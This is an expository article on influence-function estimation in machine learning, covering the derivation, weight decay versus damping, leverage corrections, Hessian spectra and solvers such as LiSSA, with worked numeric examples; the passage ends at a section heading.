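# Influence-function estimation in deep networks and how training regularisation affects its accuracy

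## What an influence function estimates and how estimates are scored

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Researchers mostly use it to estimate what the model would predict had it never seen that example. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a dataset of n examples takes n further training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method from robust statistics into deep learning, calls this "prohibitively slow".

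Influence functions are much faster than retraining, even for small models. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) applies them to a small network that analyses spectra for the Ariel space mission. Computing the influence of all 6,810 training examples in each of five data splits took 75 seconds, whereas retraining would have taken about 24 hours. For language models, checking the estimates by retraining is impractical. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored samples of five million sentences for GPT-2-type models, and checking every score would take five million training runs.

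The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss small. The gradient ∇ℓ is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. It describes the objective's curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as the parameters change. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along a particular direction. A large positive eigenvalue means the objective curves sharply upwards in that direction, one near zero means it barely curves, and a negative one means it curves downwards. A matrix is positive definite when all its eigenvalues are above zero. If H is positive definite, the objective curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl.

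### The formula, step by step

Take a model whose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The resulting parameters are θ̂. Giving one example, z, extra weight ε changes the objective to J(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ), which θ(ε) minimises. At ε = 0, θ(ε) is θ̂, the original model's parameters. At ε = −1/n, the extra term exactly cancels z's share of the average, which removes z from the objective. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) call the curve θ(ε) the response function. An influence function approximates this curve by its tangent line at ε = 0.

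To find the tangent, start from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every ε, so the left-hand side stays constant as ε varies and its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well:

[∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears. What remains there is the Hessian at the trained parameters, H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇²ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for the derivative gives

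dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Giving training point z more weight moves the parameters to lower the loss on z, and moves them furthest in directions where the training loss has low curvature. Koh and Liang say that the inverse Hessian measures the "resistance" of the other training points.

A shift in parameters is hard to interpret, so the last step converts it into a change in something measurable, usually the loss on a test example. By the chain rule,

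dℓ(z_test, θ(ε))/dε = −∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

and multiplying by ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that the test loss would rise without z, so z was helping. The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which solvers can approximate without storing the matrix. Each test example needs one such product, and its dot product with each training gradient gives the score for that training example. Grosse and colleagues consider this order of operations one of the method's main computational advantages over retraining.

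For example, suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model predicts a single parameter θ for all of them, the loss is ½(θ − y)², and λ is zero. Training then returns the mean, θ̂ = 4, and H = 1. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula estimates that removing it changes θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature from all five examples, and the remaining four contribute only four fifths of it.

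The derivation requires three conditions. First, θ̂ must be a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective is zero; otherwise the starting equation is false at ε = 0. Second, H must be invertible, because the formula divides by the curvature, which is zero along a flat direction. Third, the change must be small enough that a linear approximation stays accurate from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

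Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex objective with a positive definite Hessian, because invertibility alone is not enough. If an invertible Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the formula can still be computed, but it can predict that giving an example more weight raises the loss on that same example, which cannot happen at a true minimum. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out.

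Sign conventions also differ between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, so they keep the minus sign, and a positive score marks an example that raises the test loss. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign, so a positive score marks an example that supports the model's behaviour. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses the sign, then standardises the scores across the training set. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, subtract the weighted loss instead of adding it, so removal is ε = +1/n. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, weight the example by ε/n, so removal is ε = −1. The underlying estimate is the same throughout, but mistakes are easy to make. For example, Basu, Pope and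 Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, keep Koh and Liang's minus sign but describe the score divided by n as the change in loss after removal, when the formula gives the negative of that change.

### Weight decay and damping

There are two ways to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, and much of the dispute about the accuracy of influence estimates in deep networks depends on distinguishing them.

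Weight decay of strength λ adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective above. During training, it pulls the parameters towards zero, which changes the trained model. It also adds λ to every eigenvalue of H. The retrained models used for comparison are trained with the same penalty.

Damping by δ replaces H⁻¹ with (H + δI)⁻¹, usually because H has zero or negative eigenvalues. It is applied only after training, so it does not change the trained model or the retrained models.

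The five numbers show how much this matters. With λ = 1, θ̂ drops from 4 to 2 and H rises from 1 to 2. The estimated effect of removing the value 10 is −0.8, and retraining with the same penalty gives −0.89. Now go back to the model without weight decay and use δ = 1 instead. The matrix to invert is again 2, but the model still sits at 4, the estimate shrinks to −0.6, and the true change is still −1.5. The two constants have the same effect on the denominator, yet weight decay brought the estimate nearer to retraining and damping took it further away. (The example is unkind to damping in one respect, since its Hessian was perfectly invertible to begin with. Where H is singular there is no undamped estimate to fall back on.)

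Bae and colleagues explain that a damped estimate, which adds δ at inversion, instead approximates the effect of retraining with an extra penalty, (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², on distance from the model's current parameters. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises distance from zero. In the five-number example, retraining on this modified objective changes θ by −0.67, fairly close to the damped estimate of −0.6.

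With many parameters, damping can change the order of the examples as well as shrink their estimated influence. A direction with eigenvalue e has weight 1/e in the undamped formula and 1/(e + δ) in the damped one. With δ = 0.01, the weight of a direction with eigenvalue 10 is practically unchanged, but the weight of one with eigenvalue 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91. Examples whose influence comes from flat directions therefore lose most of it.

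Papers use λ for different quantities. Bae and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues use it for damping, as do Koh and Liang in their experiment on a neural network, while Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use it for weight decay. From here on, λ means weight decay and δ means damping, whatever letter a source uses. One experiment often has both. For example, Bae and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with λ = 0.0005 and inverted with δ = 0.001.

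Values of λ from different papers are also not always directly comparable. Koh and colleagues add the penalty to the sum of the losses rather than their average, so their λ has to be divided by n for comparison. Basu and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the penalty, which adds 2λ rather than λ to the Hessian's diagonal. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so deleting an example also deletes 1/n of the penalty. This matches retraining code that averages over the remaining n − 1 examples and leaves λ unchanged. Keeping the full penalty instead makes little difference when n is large.

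### Scoring estimates against retraining

To test the estimates, researchers choose a test example and a set of training examples, retrain the model without each training example in turn, and record how the loss on the test example changes. They then compare these changes with the estimated ones.

Each of those choices affects the result. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang tested the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence. In their smallest experiment, Basu and colleagues used the test example with the highest loss and the top 16.6% of training examples. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 examples at random. The effects of strongly influential examples tend to span a wider range, so a given amount of noise reduces the agreement less, and a test restricted to those examples is probably easier to pass.

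Retraining can start from the trained parameters (a warm start) or from the original initialisation (a cold start). Both reach the same minimum if the objective is strictly convex. Training a neural network can end at many different parameter settings, so the two procedures can give different values for the "true" effect of the same deletion.

The usual measure of agreement is a correlation coefficient. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of estimated and true changes lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it measures only how well the estimates order the examples. Basu and colleagues often prefer Spearman, on the grounds that most people who use such methods want the influential examples ranked by importance.

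Neither coefficient registers an error of overall scale. The five-number model, without weight decay, gives these changes in θ:

| Value removed | Change after retraining | Influence estimate | Damped estimate (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 |

Each undamped influence estimate is 80% of the true change, and each damped estimate is 40% of it. The damped estimates, in the last column, have an average error of 0.36, three times the 0.12 of the undamped ones. Yet both sets of estimates have Pearson and Spearman correlations of exactly 1 with the retraining results. Neither correlation depends on the scale of the estimates, so dividing them all by a thousand would not change either score.

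This happens with real data too. When Koh and colleagues removed groups of examples from the training data of logistic regression models, they found Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 but large absolute and relative errors, with the estimates mostly too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, also found that influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removal, across image, text and audio datasets. The order of the estimates is enough for choosing the 50 training examples most worth inspecting. Estimating how far a prediction would move also requires accurate sizes, and a high Spearman correlation is no evidence of those.

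The two coefficients can also differ. If the influence estimate for the value 10 stays the same but the other four are reversed, so that they run 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 down the table, Pearson correlation is still 0.8 because the one extreme point largely determines it. Spearman correlation is 0. Bae and colleagues report a milder case for VGG13, a convolutional network, on handwritten digits. Its influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of −0.07 with the results of cold-start retraining. A single coefficient from a handful of deletions is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of influence estimates, and a plot of the individual points is more informative.

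Many recent papers delete random subsets of the data instead of single examples and report the linear datamodeling score. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines this score as the Spearman correlation between summed influence scores and the outputs of the retrained models. Because it is a rank correlation, it also does not depend on the overall scale of the influence scores.

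## Convex models with an L2 penalty, where the estimate works (1974 to 2019)

Statisticians first used influence functions to judge estimators. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the distribution of the data and took, in essence, its first derivative. This derivative measures how much the estimate changes when a little extra data is added at a given value. As that value becomes more extreme, the change grows without limit for the mean but levels off for a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Such comparisons need no particular dataset, and they helped statisticians design estimators that withstand a few bad observations. Koh and colleagues also credit a 1972 memorandum by L. A. Jaeckel, who called the method the infinitesimal jackknife.

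Regression diagnostics, by contrast, start from a given dataset and look for the rows on which the fit depends. In *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, Welsch and Kuh (1977) worried that computers had left economists "a great deal further away from data" than desk calculators had. Large economic models had grown from twenty equations to a thousand in twenty years, and oddities in the data were easier to miss. They proposed having the computer delete each row in turn and report what changed. They left open what to do with an influential row, since it might be a recording error or the most informative observation in the set. Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) proposed a single measure of how much each data point contributes to the least-squares estimate. Koh and Liang took their formula for the change in parameters from Cook and Weisberg's textbook *Residuals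 and Influence in Regression* (1982).

Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve had been valuable for formulating robust estimators but might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics, because it relies on the true distribution behind the data. A derivative is also less necessary in linear regression, because a simple formula gives the exact effect of deleting observations.

### Leverage and the exact effect of a deletion

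Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty, the same penalty as weight decay. It minimises

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where xᵢ holds the features of example i and yᵢ is its label. The losses are summed here instead of averaged, so this λ is n times the λ in the objective J above. The Hessian is A = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI. Let (x, y) be the example to delete and r = y − xᵀθ̂ its residual, the gap between its label and the model's prediction. The gradient of its loss is −r x, so the influence estimate of the change in parameters is −A⁻¹x r.

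That estimate keeps the old Hessian, although deleting the example also removes xxᵀ from it. A Newton step corrects this: it uses the Hessian of the remaining examples and jumps to the minimum of the quadratic approximation at the current parameters. The ridge objective is itself quadratic, so one step lands exactly on the retrained solution:

exact change = −(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ x r

The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, turns (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x into A⁻¹x / (1 − xᵀA⁻¹x). Therefore

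exact change = influence estimate / (1 − h), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x

The quantity h is the example's leverage, the amount its fitted value rises when its own label rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1. Welsch and Kuh derive the deletion formula for ordinary least squares. They also show that ridge regression is ordinary least squares on a dataset with one extra row per parameter, each with the label zero, so the formula applies to ridge regression too.

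Rearranging it shows that the influence estimate misses exactly a fraction h of the true change. Take a model with one parameter and two training points, (1, 1) and (2, 3), and delete the second:

| λ | Trained θ̂ | Leverage h | Influence estimate | True change | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.8 | −0.08 | −0.40 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.533 | 40% |
| 35 | 0.175 | 0.1 | −0.133 | −0.147 | 10% |

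A stronger penalty adds to the Hessian, which lowers leverage and with it the relative error. The true effect of deleting the example can still grow, as it does between λ = 0 and λ = 5. At λ = 35 the estimate is close to retraining, but the model fits the data poorly, predicting 0.175 and 0.35 for labels of 1 and 3.

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) interprets the estimate in a way that explains why it falls short. To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its label to the model's current prediction. With λ = 0, the model predicts 2.8 for the second point, and changing that label from 3 to 2.8 does change θ by −0.08. But the second point itself pulled the prediction up to 2.8. A model trained on the first point alone predicts 2, and moving the label to 2 gives the full change of −0.40. An example with high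 leverage therefore reduces its own residual, which makes the estimate understate its influence. Welsch and Kuh likewise warn that some of the most influential points can have very small residuals.

They also compute how fast the coefficients change as an example's weight falls from 1 to 0. The slope at full weight is the influence estimate, and at zero weight the slope is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − h)². For the second point at λ = 0, it rises from 0.08 to 2, a 25-fold increase. The tangent line at full weight therefore approximates the curve poorly, even though the model is linear and the objective is convex.

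Unequal leverage can make the ranking of influence estimates wrong, as well as their sizes. At λ = 0, the estimate for deleting the first point is +0.08, the same size as the estimate for the second. But the first point's leverage is only 0.2, so the true change from deleting it is +0.10, a quarter of the size of the true change for the second. In the earlier five-number example, every value had a leverage of 0.2, so every undamped estimate was 80% of the true change and the ranking was correct.

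Damping does not fix this, because it shrinks the estimate without changing the trained model. With λ = 0 and δ = 5, the estimate for the second point drops to −0.04. The damped matrix would give a leverage of 0.4, which is misleading because the trained model's leverage is still 0.8.

Without a penalty, the leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters p, so their average over n examples is p/n. Welsch and Kuh suggest treating anything above 2p/n as high. A penalty lowers the total below p. As a rough rule, a single-example estimate should be accurate when there are many more examples than parameters, or when the penalty is strong enough to make up for having too few examples. When parameters outnumber examples and the penalty is tiny, leverage is typically close to 1 for every example. This situation also arises with wide neural networks.

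### Single deletions in logistic regression

The Hessian of the logistic regression loss changes with the parameters, so the (1 − h) formula is no longer exact. The loss is still convex, and an L2 penalty makes it strictly convex, which satisfies the assumptions of the influence formula.

For the handwritten-digit test mentioned earlier, Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 images in ten classes, with 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty of 0.01. They reported that the estimated and actual effects of the 500 deletions on the loss for one misclassified test image "matched closely", but gave no correlation coefficient. A close match would be expected from the leverage rule, since p/n is about 0.14 even before the penalty lowers it.

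The result also held when the inverse-Hessian-vector product was approximated by random sampling instead of solved precisely. Averaging ten runs, each with 5,000 sampled examples, gave accurate estimates with fewer samples in total than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

The estimate can fail even when the objective is convex and includes a penalty. Koh and Liang also trained a linear support vector machine to separate 1s from 7s, using the hinge loss. This loss consists of two straight segments joined at a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The computed Hessian therefore contained almost nothing except the penalty, and the influence estimates were far too large. Koh and Liang then kept the same trained model but replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when computing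 influence. For the 100 most influential examples, the new estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. A much smoother curve still gave 0.91.

### Removing groups

Koh and colleagues tested much larger changes than deleting one of 55,000 examples, removing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data at a time. They used logistic regression on five datasets (hospital readmissions, spam, dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases) and chose λ by cross-validation. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups of training examples and retrained the model without each group in turn.

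The groups of training examples were designed to make the approximation fail. Some contained examples with similar features or similar gradients, and others contained examples that all pushed the loss on one test point in the same direction. Random groups served as a comparison. The estimate for a group's effect on a test point is the sum of its members' estimates, so it doesn't account for how the members' effects compound.

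The influence estimate can be far too small for deleting a group of near-duplicates. For a linear classifier, Koh and colleagues prove that when a group consists of k copies of one example, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by (1 − kh), where h is the leverage of one copy. If 50 copies each have a leverage of 0.01, the estimate is about 1% too small for deleting one of them and 50% too small for deleting all 50.

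Even so, the rankings remained accurate, with the high Spearman correlations already mentioned for the prediction on a test point, the loss on it, and the loss on the removed examples themselves. The estimates tended to understate the size of effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so a linear estimate exaggerates decreases, which can offset the shortfall in the estimated parameter change. Koh and colleagues suggest using influence to estimate the new parameters and then computing the loss at those parameters, which avoids the linear approximation of the loss but takes some extra computation.

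Results were similar for groups that arose naturally. In the chemical and disease data, each group held the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and the Spearman correlation for overall test loss was 1. In MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, each group held the examples written by one crowdworker, and the correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the genre of the test sentences.

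Koh and colleagues split the error into two parts, the gap between the influence estimate and a Newton step, and the gap between the Newton step and retraining. The second gap was small on most of the datasets, although larger for hospital readmissions, so most of the error came from keeping the old Hessian after removing the group. Their bound on the second gap is inversely proportional to the cube of σ + λ, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the unpenalised Hessian. In a separate experiment on four datasets, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining generally rose as they increased the penalty λ.

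Influence estimates can still rank groups of points badly. Koh and colleagues constructed a dataset of 120 points in 60 dimensions with a very weak penalty, then searched for pairs of points and a test point for which the estimate would be inaccurate. For some pairs, the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. In a second dataset, made of repeated points along two axes, leverage grew much faster along one axis than the other, and a group with a low estimate could have a large effect. Their theory allowed much worse rankings than they saw on real data, and they left the reason open.

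### Correcting for leverage

Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence function divides each example's estimate by that example's (1 − h) and sums the results over a group. When a single example is deleted, the result is exact for ridge regression and equals the Newton step for logistic regression, where h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, p is now the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. The rescaled function reuses the original inverse Hessian, whereas a full Newton step needs a new one for every group. In their experiments, the rescaled function took hardly any longer to compute than the ordinary influence function.

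If most examples in a dataset have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies all the estimates by roughly the same number. This would explain why Koh and colleagues found that the estimates ranked effects well but understated their size. The ranking should fail when leverage varies more, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case in a classifier for cats and dogs with 2,048 features and 9,600 images. The relationship between the influence estimates and the retraining results depended on how the groups were chosen, and the estimates ranked the groups incorrectly, but the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

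The correction matters most when the number of features approaches or exceeds the number of examples and the penalty is weak. On film reviews with 512 features, ordinary and rescaled influence agreed when reviews far outnumbered features, but ordinary influence became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of reviews. On the dog and fish images, with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, ordinary influence was accurate only under strong regularisation, while rescaled influence was also accurate at weak penalties.

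*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives error rates for both methods in logistic regression on random Gaussian data with d features, where n is much larger than d². Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step for deleting one random example has an error of about d/n², while the influence estimate has an error of about d^(3/2)/n². With 100 features, the Newton step's error is therefore roughly a tenth as large. The true change is about √d/n, so the relative error of the influence estimate is about d/n, which is again the average leverage.

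Rescaling can be inaccurate for groups because it corrects each example separately. For the 50 copies with a leverage of 0.01 each, it raises the estimate by about 1%, but the estimate for removing the whole group should double. The accuracy guarantee for rescaled influence therefore assumes that different examples overlap little in the directions they affect. Real groups can fall between identical copies and examples with little overlap, and Rubinstein and Hopkins report visible errors on a set of sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews. All their tests used logistic regression, mostly on features from a pretrained network whose parameters stayed fixed, so the Hessian was small enough to invert and had no negative eigenvalues.

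## Inverting the Hessian of a neural network (2017)

The results for convex models depend on all of the Hessian's eigenvalues being positive, which isn't guaranteed when training adjusts every layer of a network instead of only the last one. Many eigenvalues are close to zero, some are negative, and training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The matrix is also too big to handle directly. For VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, it would have about 784 trillion entries.

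### What the spectrum looks like

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two matrices. The first, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. The second comes from the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the outputs, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and any negative curvature must come from the second matrix.

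A simple count explains most of the zeros. In a ten-class problem, each training example can add at most nine curved directions to the Gauss-Newton part. With 50,000 examples, that is at most 450,000 of VGG11's 28 million directions, so this part is exactly flat in more than 98% of them. The spectra measured in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) fit this, with a large pile of eigenvalues at zero, a bulk spread around it, and roughly as many large outliers as there are classes. The outliers come from the Gauss-Newton part and most of the bulk from the rest of the Hessian. A bigger network does not help; in the small networks of *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), extra parameters only added eigenvalues at and around zero.

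Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, estimated the largest and the average eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian for five larger models, two for images and three for language:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Average eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.0013 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.0008 |
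| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.000009 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.000006 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.00008 |

Even in ResNet-18, the largest eigenvalue is about 200,000 times the average.

Negative eigenvalues are usually small compared with the large positive ones. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) finds them orders of magnitude smaller at the end of training, and takes their presence as a sign that training has not yet found a local minimum. Longer training might then remove them. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) gives some support for this, reporting that the sum of the negative eigenvalues varied linearly with the training loss in a network with 6,220 parameters trained on 500 handwritten digits.

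Results for larger models are less encouraging, because negative eigenvalues can remain after training. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports that VGG11 still had them after hundreds of epochs, two cuts to the learning rate and a search over 100 initial learning rates. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) tracks the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one during fine-tuning of three pretrained language models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 Large and BART). The ratio behaved differently from model to model and did not consistently decline. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues fine-tuned an image model with 300 million parameters and ended at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Negative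 eigenvalues made up 7% of the total magnitude of the top 100.

### What each problem does to an estimate

Take a model with three directions, two of them with the eigenvalues from the earlier damping example (10 and 0.001) and a third with −0.005. Suppose a training example has a gradient of 1 along the first direction and 0.05 along each of the others. Its influence on its own loss, leaving out the factor 1/n, is the sum of the squared gradient components times their weights:

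| Eigenvalue | Weight, undamped | Weight, δ = 0.01 | Contribution, undamped | Contribution, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 2.50 | 0.23 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 200 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 2.10 | 0.83 |

Damping removes most of the example's influence in the nearly flat direction, but it makes the estimate less sensitive to errors, which can be serious. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues show that if sampling noise affects the Hessian equally in all directions, the variance of the estimate along each eigenvector grows roughly as 1/e², where e is the eigenvalue. The variance is then about 100 million times as large for an eigenvalue of 0.001 as for an eigenvalue of 10.

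In the third direction, damping replaces a negative contribution, which cannot occur at a true minimum, with a positive one whose size depends almost entirely on δ. The weight is 67 at δ = 0.02 and 1,000 at δ = 0.006, and at δ = 0.005 the matrix is singular. Any smaller δ leaves the weight negative, and very large in magnitude if δ is just below 0.005. Damping therefore has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue by a comfortable margin. Even then, in this example, the direction with negative curvature gets more than twice the weight of the nearly flat one.

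The undamped formula still has a meaning when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove that the Hessian only needs to be invertible, even if the loss is not convex. If the trained parameters are a stationary point, slightly changing an example's weight produces a new stationary point nearby, and the formula gives the first-order shift. At a saddle point, it therefore describes how the saddle moves, but retraining is not guaranteed to end at the new saddle.

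Stopping before the gradient reaches zero turns out to be a milder problem, at least close to a minimum. Koh and Liang call the leftover gradient g and work out the Newton step from the current parameters after example z gains weight ε:

Newton step ≈ −H⁻¹g − ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ)

The first term is the change that further training would make anyway, and it is the same for every z. The second term is the influence estimate. To first order, unfinished training therefore adds the same constant to the true effect of every deletion, so it changes neither the ranking of the examples nor the Pearson correlation. The argument drops the terms in which ε multiplies g, so it weakens as g grows.

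### Solving the system without building the matrix

Koh and Liang avoided storing the Hessian by using only its products with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. They computed it with an exact algorithm that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. Computing the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance would give only an approximation. Two methods can then compute H⁻¹v from such products.

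**Conjugate gradient** treats the inversion as a minimisation. The function

q(t) = ½ tᵀHt − vᵀt

has the gradient Ht − v, which is zero exactly when t = H⁻¹v. The method starts at t = 0 and computes the residual v − Ht, the part of v that t does not yet account for. It moves t along a search direction d by the squared length of the residual divided by dᵀHd, the curvature along d. Then it recomputes the residual and combines it with the old direction to get a new one, chosen so that the next step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. With p parameters the answer is exact after p steps, though a good approximation often needs far fewer. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set, which is why Grosse and colleagues describe the method as less common for influence functions in neural networks.

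**LiSSA**, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, uses small random samples instead. It starts with u₀ = v and repeats

uⱼ = v + (I − H̃)uⱼ₋₁

where H̃ is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, or of a small batch. On average, this adds up the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + … . Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue e, the series is 1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + …, which equals 1/e as long as e lies between 0 and 2. Because they sample single examples, Koh and Liang impose a stricter condition, that no example's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1. Where this fails, they scale the loss down.

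Later versions make the scaling and the damping explicit. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the update as uⱼ = v + (I − α(H̃ + δI))uⱼ₋₁, with a step size α small enough that α(H̃ + δI) has no eigenvalue above 1. The limit is (H + δI)⁻¹v/α, so the last step is to multiply by α. Reducing α does not help if H̃ + δI has a negative eigenvalue e, because 1 − αe is above 1 for every positive α and the terms of the series grow. The series converges only if the damping δ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of H̃.

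Koh and Liang found LiSSA significantly faster than conjugate gradient. They ran it until the result stabilised, then averaged several runs to reduce noise. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that LiSSA's updates are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent on q(t), given the same starting point and samples. Standard results about gradient descent therefore apply, and Klochkov and Liu use them to choose the settings. The step size should be about 1/(λ + δ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue, and the number of steps should be a small multiple of 1/(αδ). With δ = 5, their recommendations range from 150 steps for ResNet-18 to 2,000 for Mistral.

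They also found that the batch must be large enough. For ResNet-18 they recommend 100 images. Batches of 10 converged more slowly, even after averaging ten runs so that the total amount of data was the same as for a single run with 100. Koh and Liang's single-example sampling worked for logistic regression, but it is a poor default for deep networks. (Language models are easier in this respect, since each token counts towards the batch and one sequence is enough.)

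Setting δ = 5 keeps the number of steps low. By the same rule, δ = 0.01 would require about 54,000 steps for ResNet-18. But 5 is almost 4,000 times that model's average eigenvalue, so nearly every direction gets a weight of about 0.2, and the damped inverse does little except reduce the weight of the few outliers.

### Why stopping early acts as damping

LiSSA always stops after a finite number of terms. With k terms, and after the final multiplication by α, a direction with eigenvalue e gets the weight

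(1 − (1 − αe)ᵏ) / e

This is close to 1/e when αek is large and about αk when αek is small. Damping has a similar effect, since 1/(e + δ) is close to 1/e for large eigenvalues and close to 1/δ for small ones. Stopping after k terms therefore acts much like damping with δ = 1/(αk). Bae and colleagues, who credit the result to Vicol and colleagues, list this implicit damping among the biases that a solver can introduce.

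For the three eigenvalues above, with α = 0.1 and no explicit damping, the weights are:

| Eigenvalue | 1,000 terms | 10,000 terms | 100,000 terms | Exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| −0.005 | 130 | 29,000 | about 10²⁴ | −200 |

After 1,000 terms, the implied damping is 0.01 and the nearly flat direction has a weight of 95, close to the 91 that explicit damping of 0.01 gives. Reaching the exact weight of 1,000 takes about 100,000 terms, and by then the direction with negative curvature dominates the result. The result never stabilises, and a short run appears stable only because it stops before the divergence shows. Its output depends on the number of terms, so two studies that report the same δ can use different effective damping if one ran LiSSA for longer.

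### Koh and Liang's convolutional network

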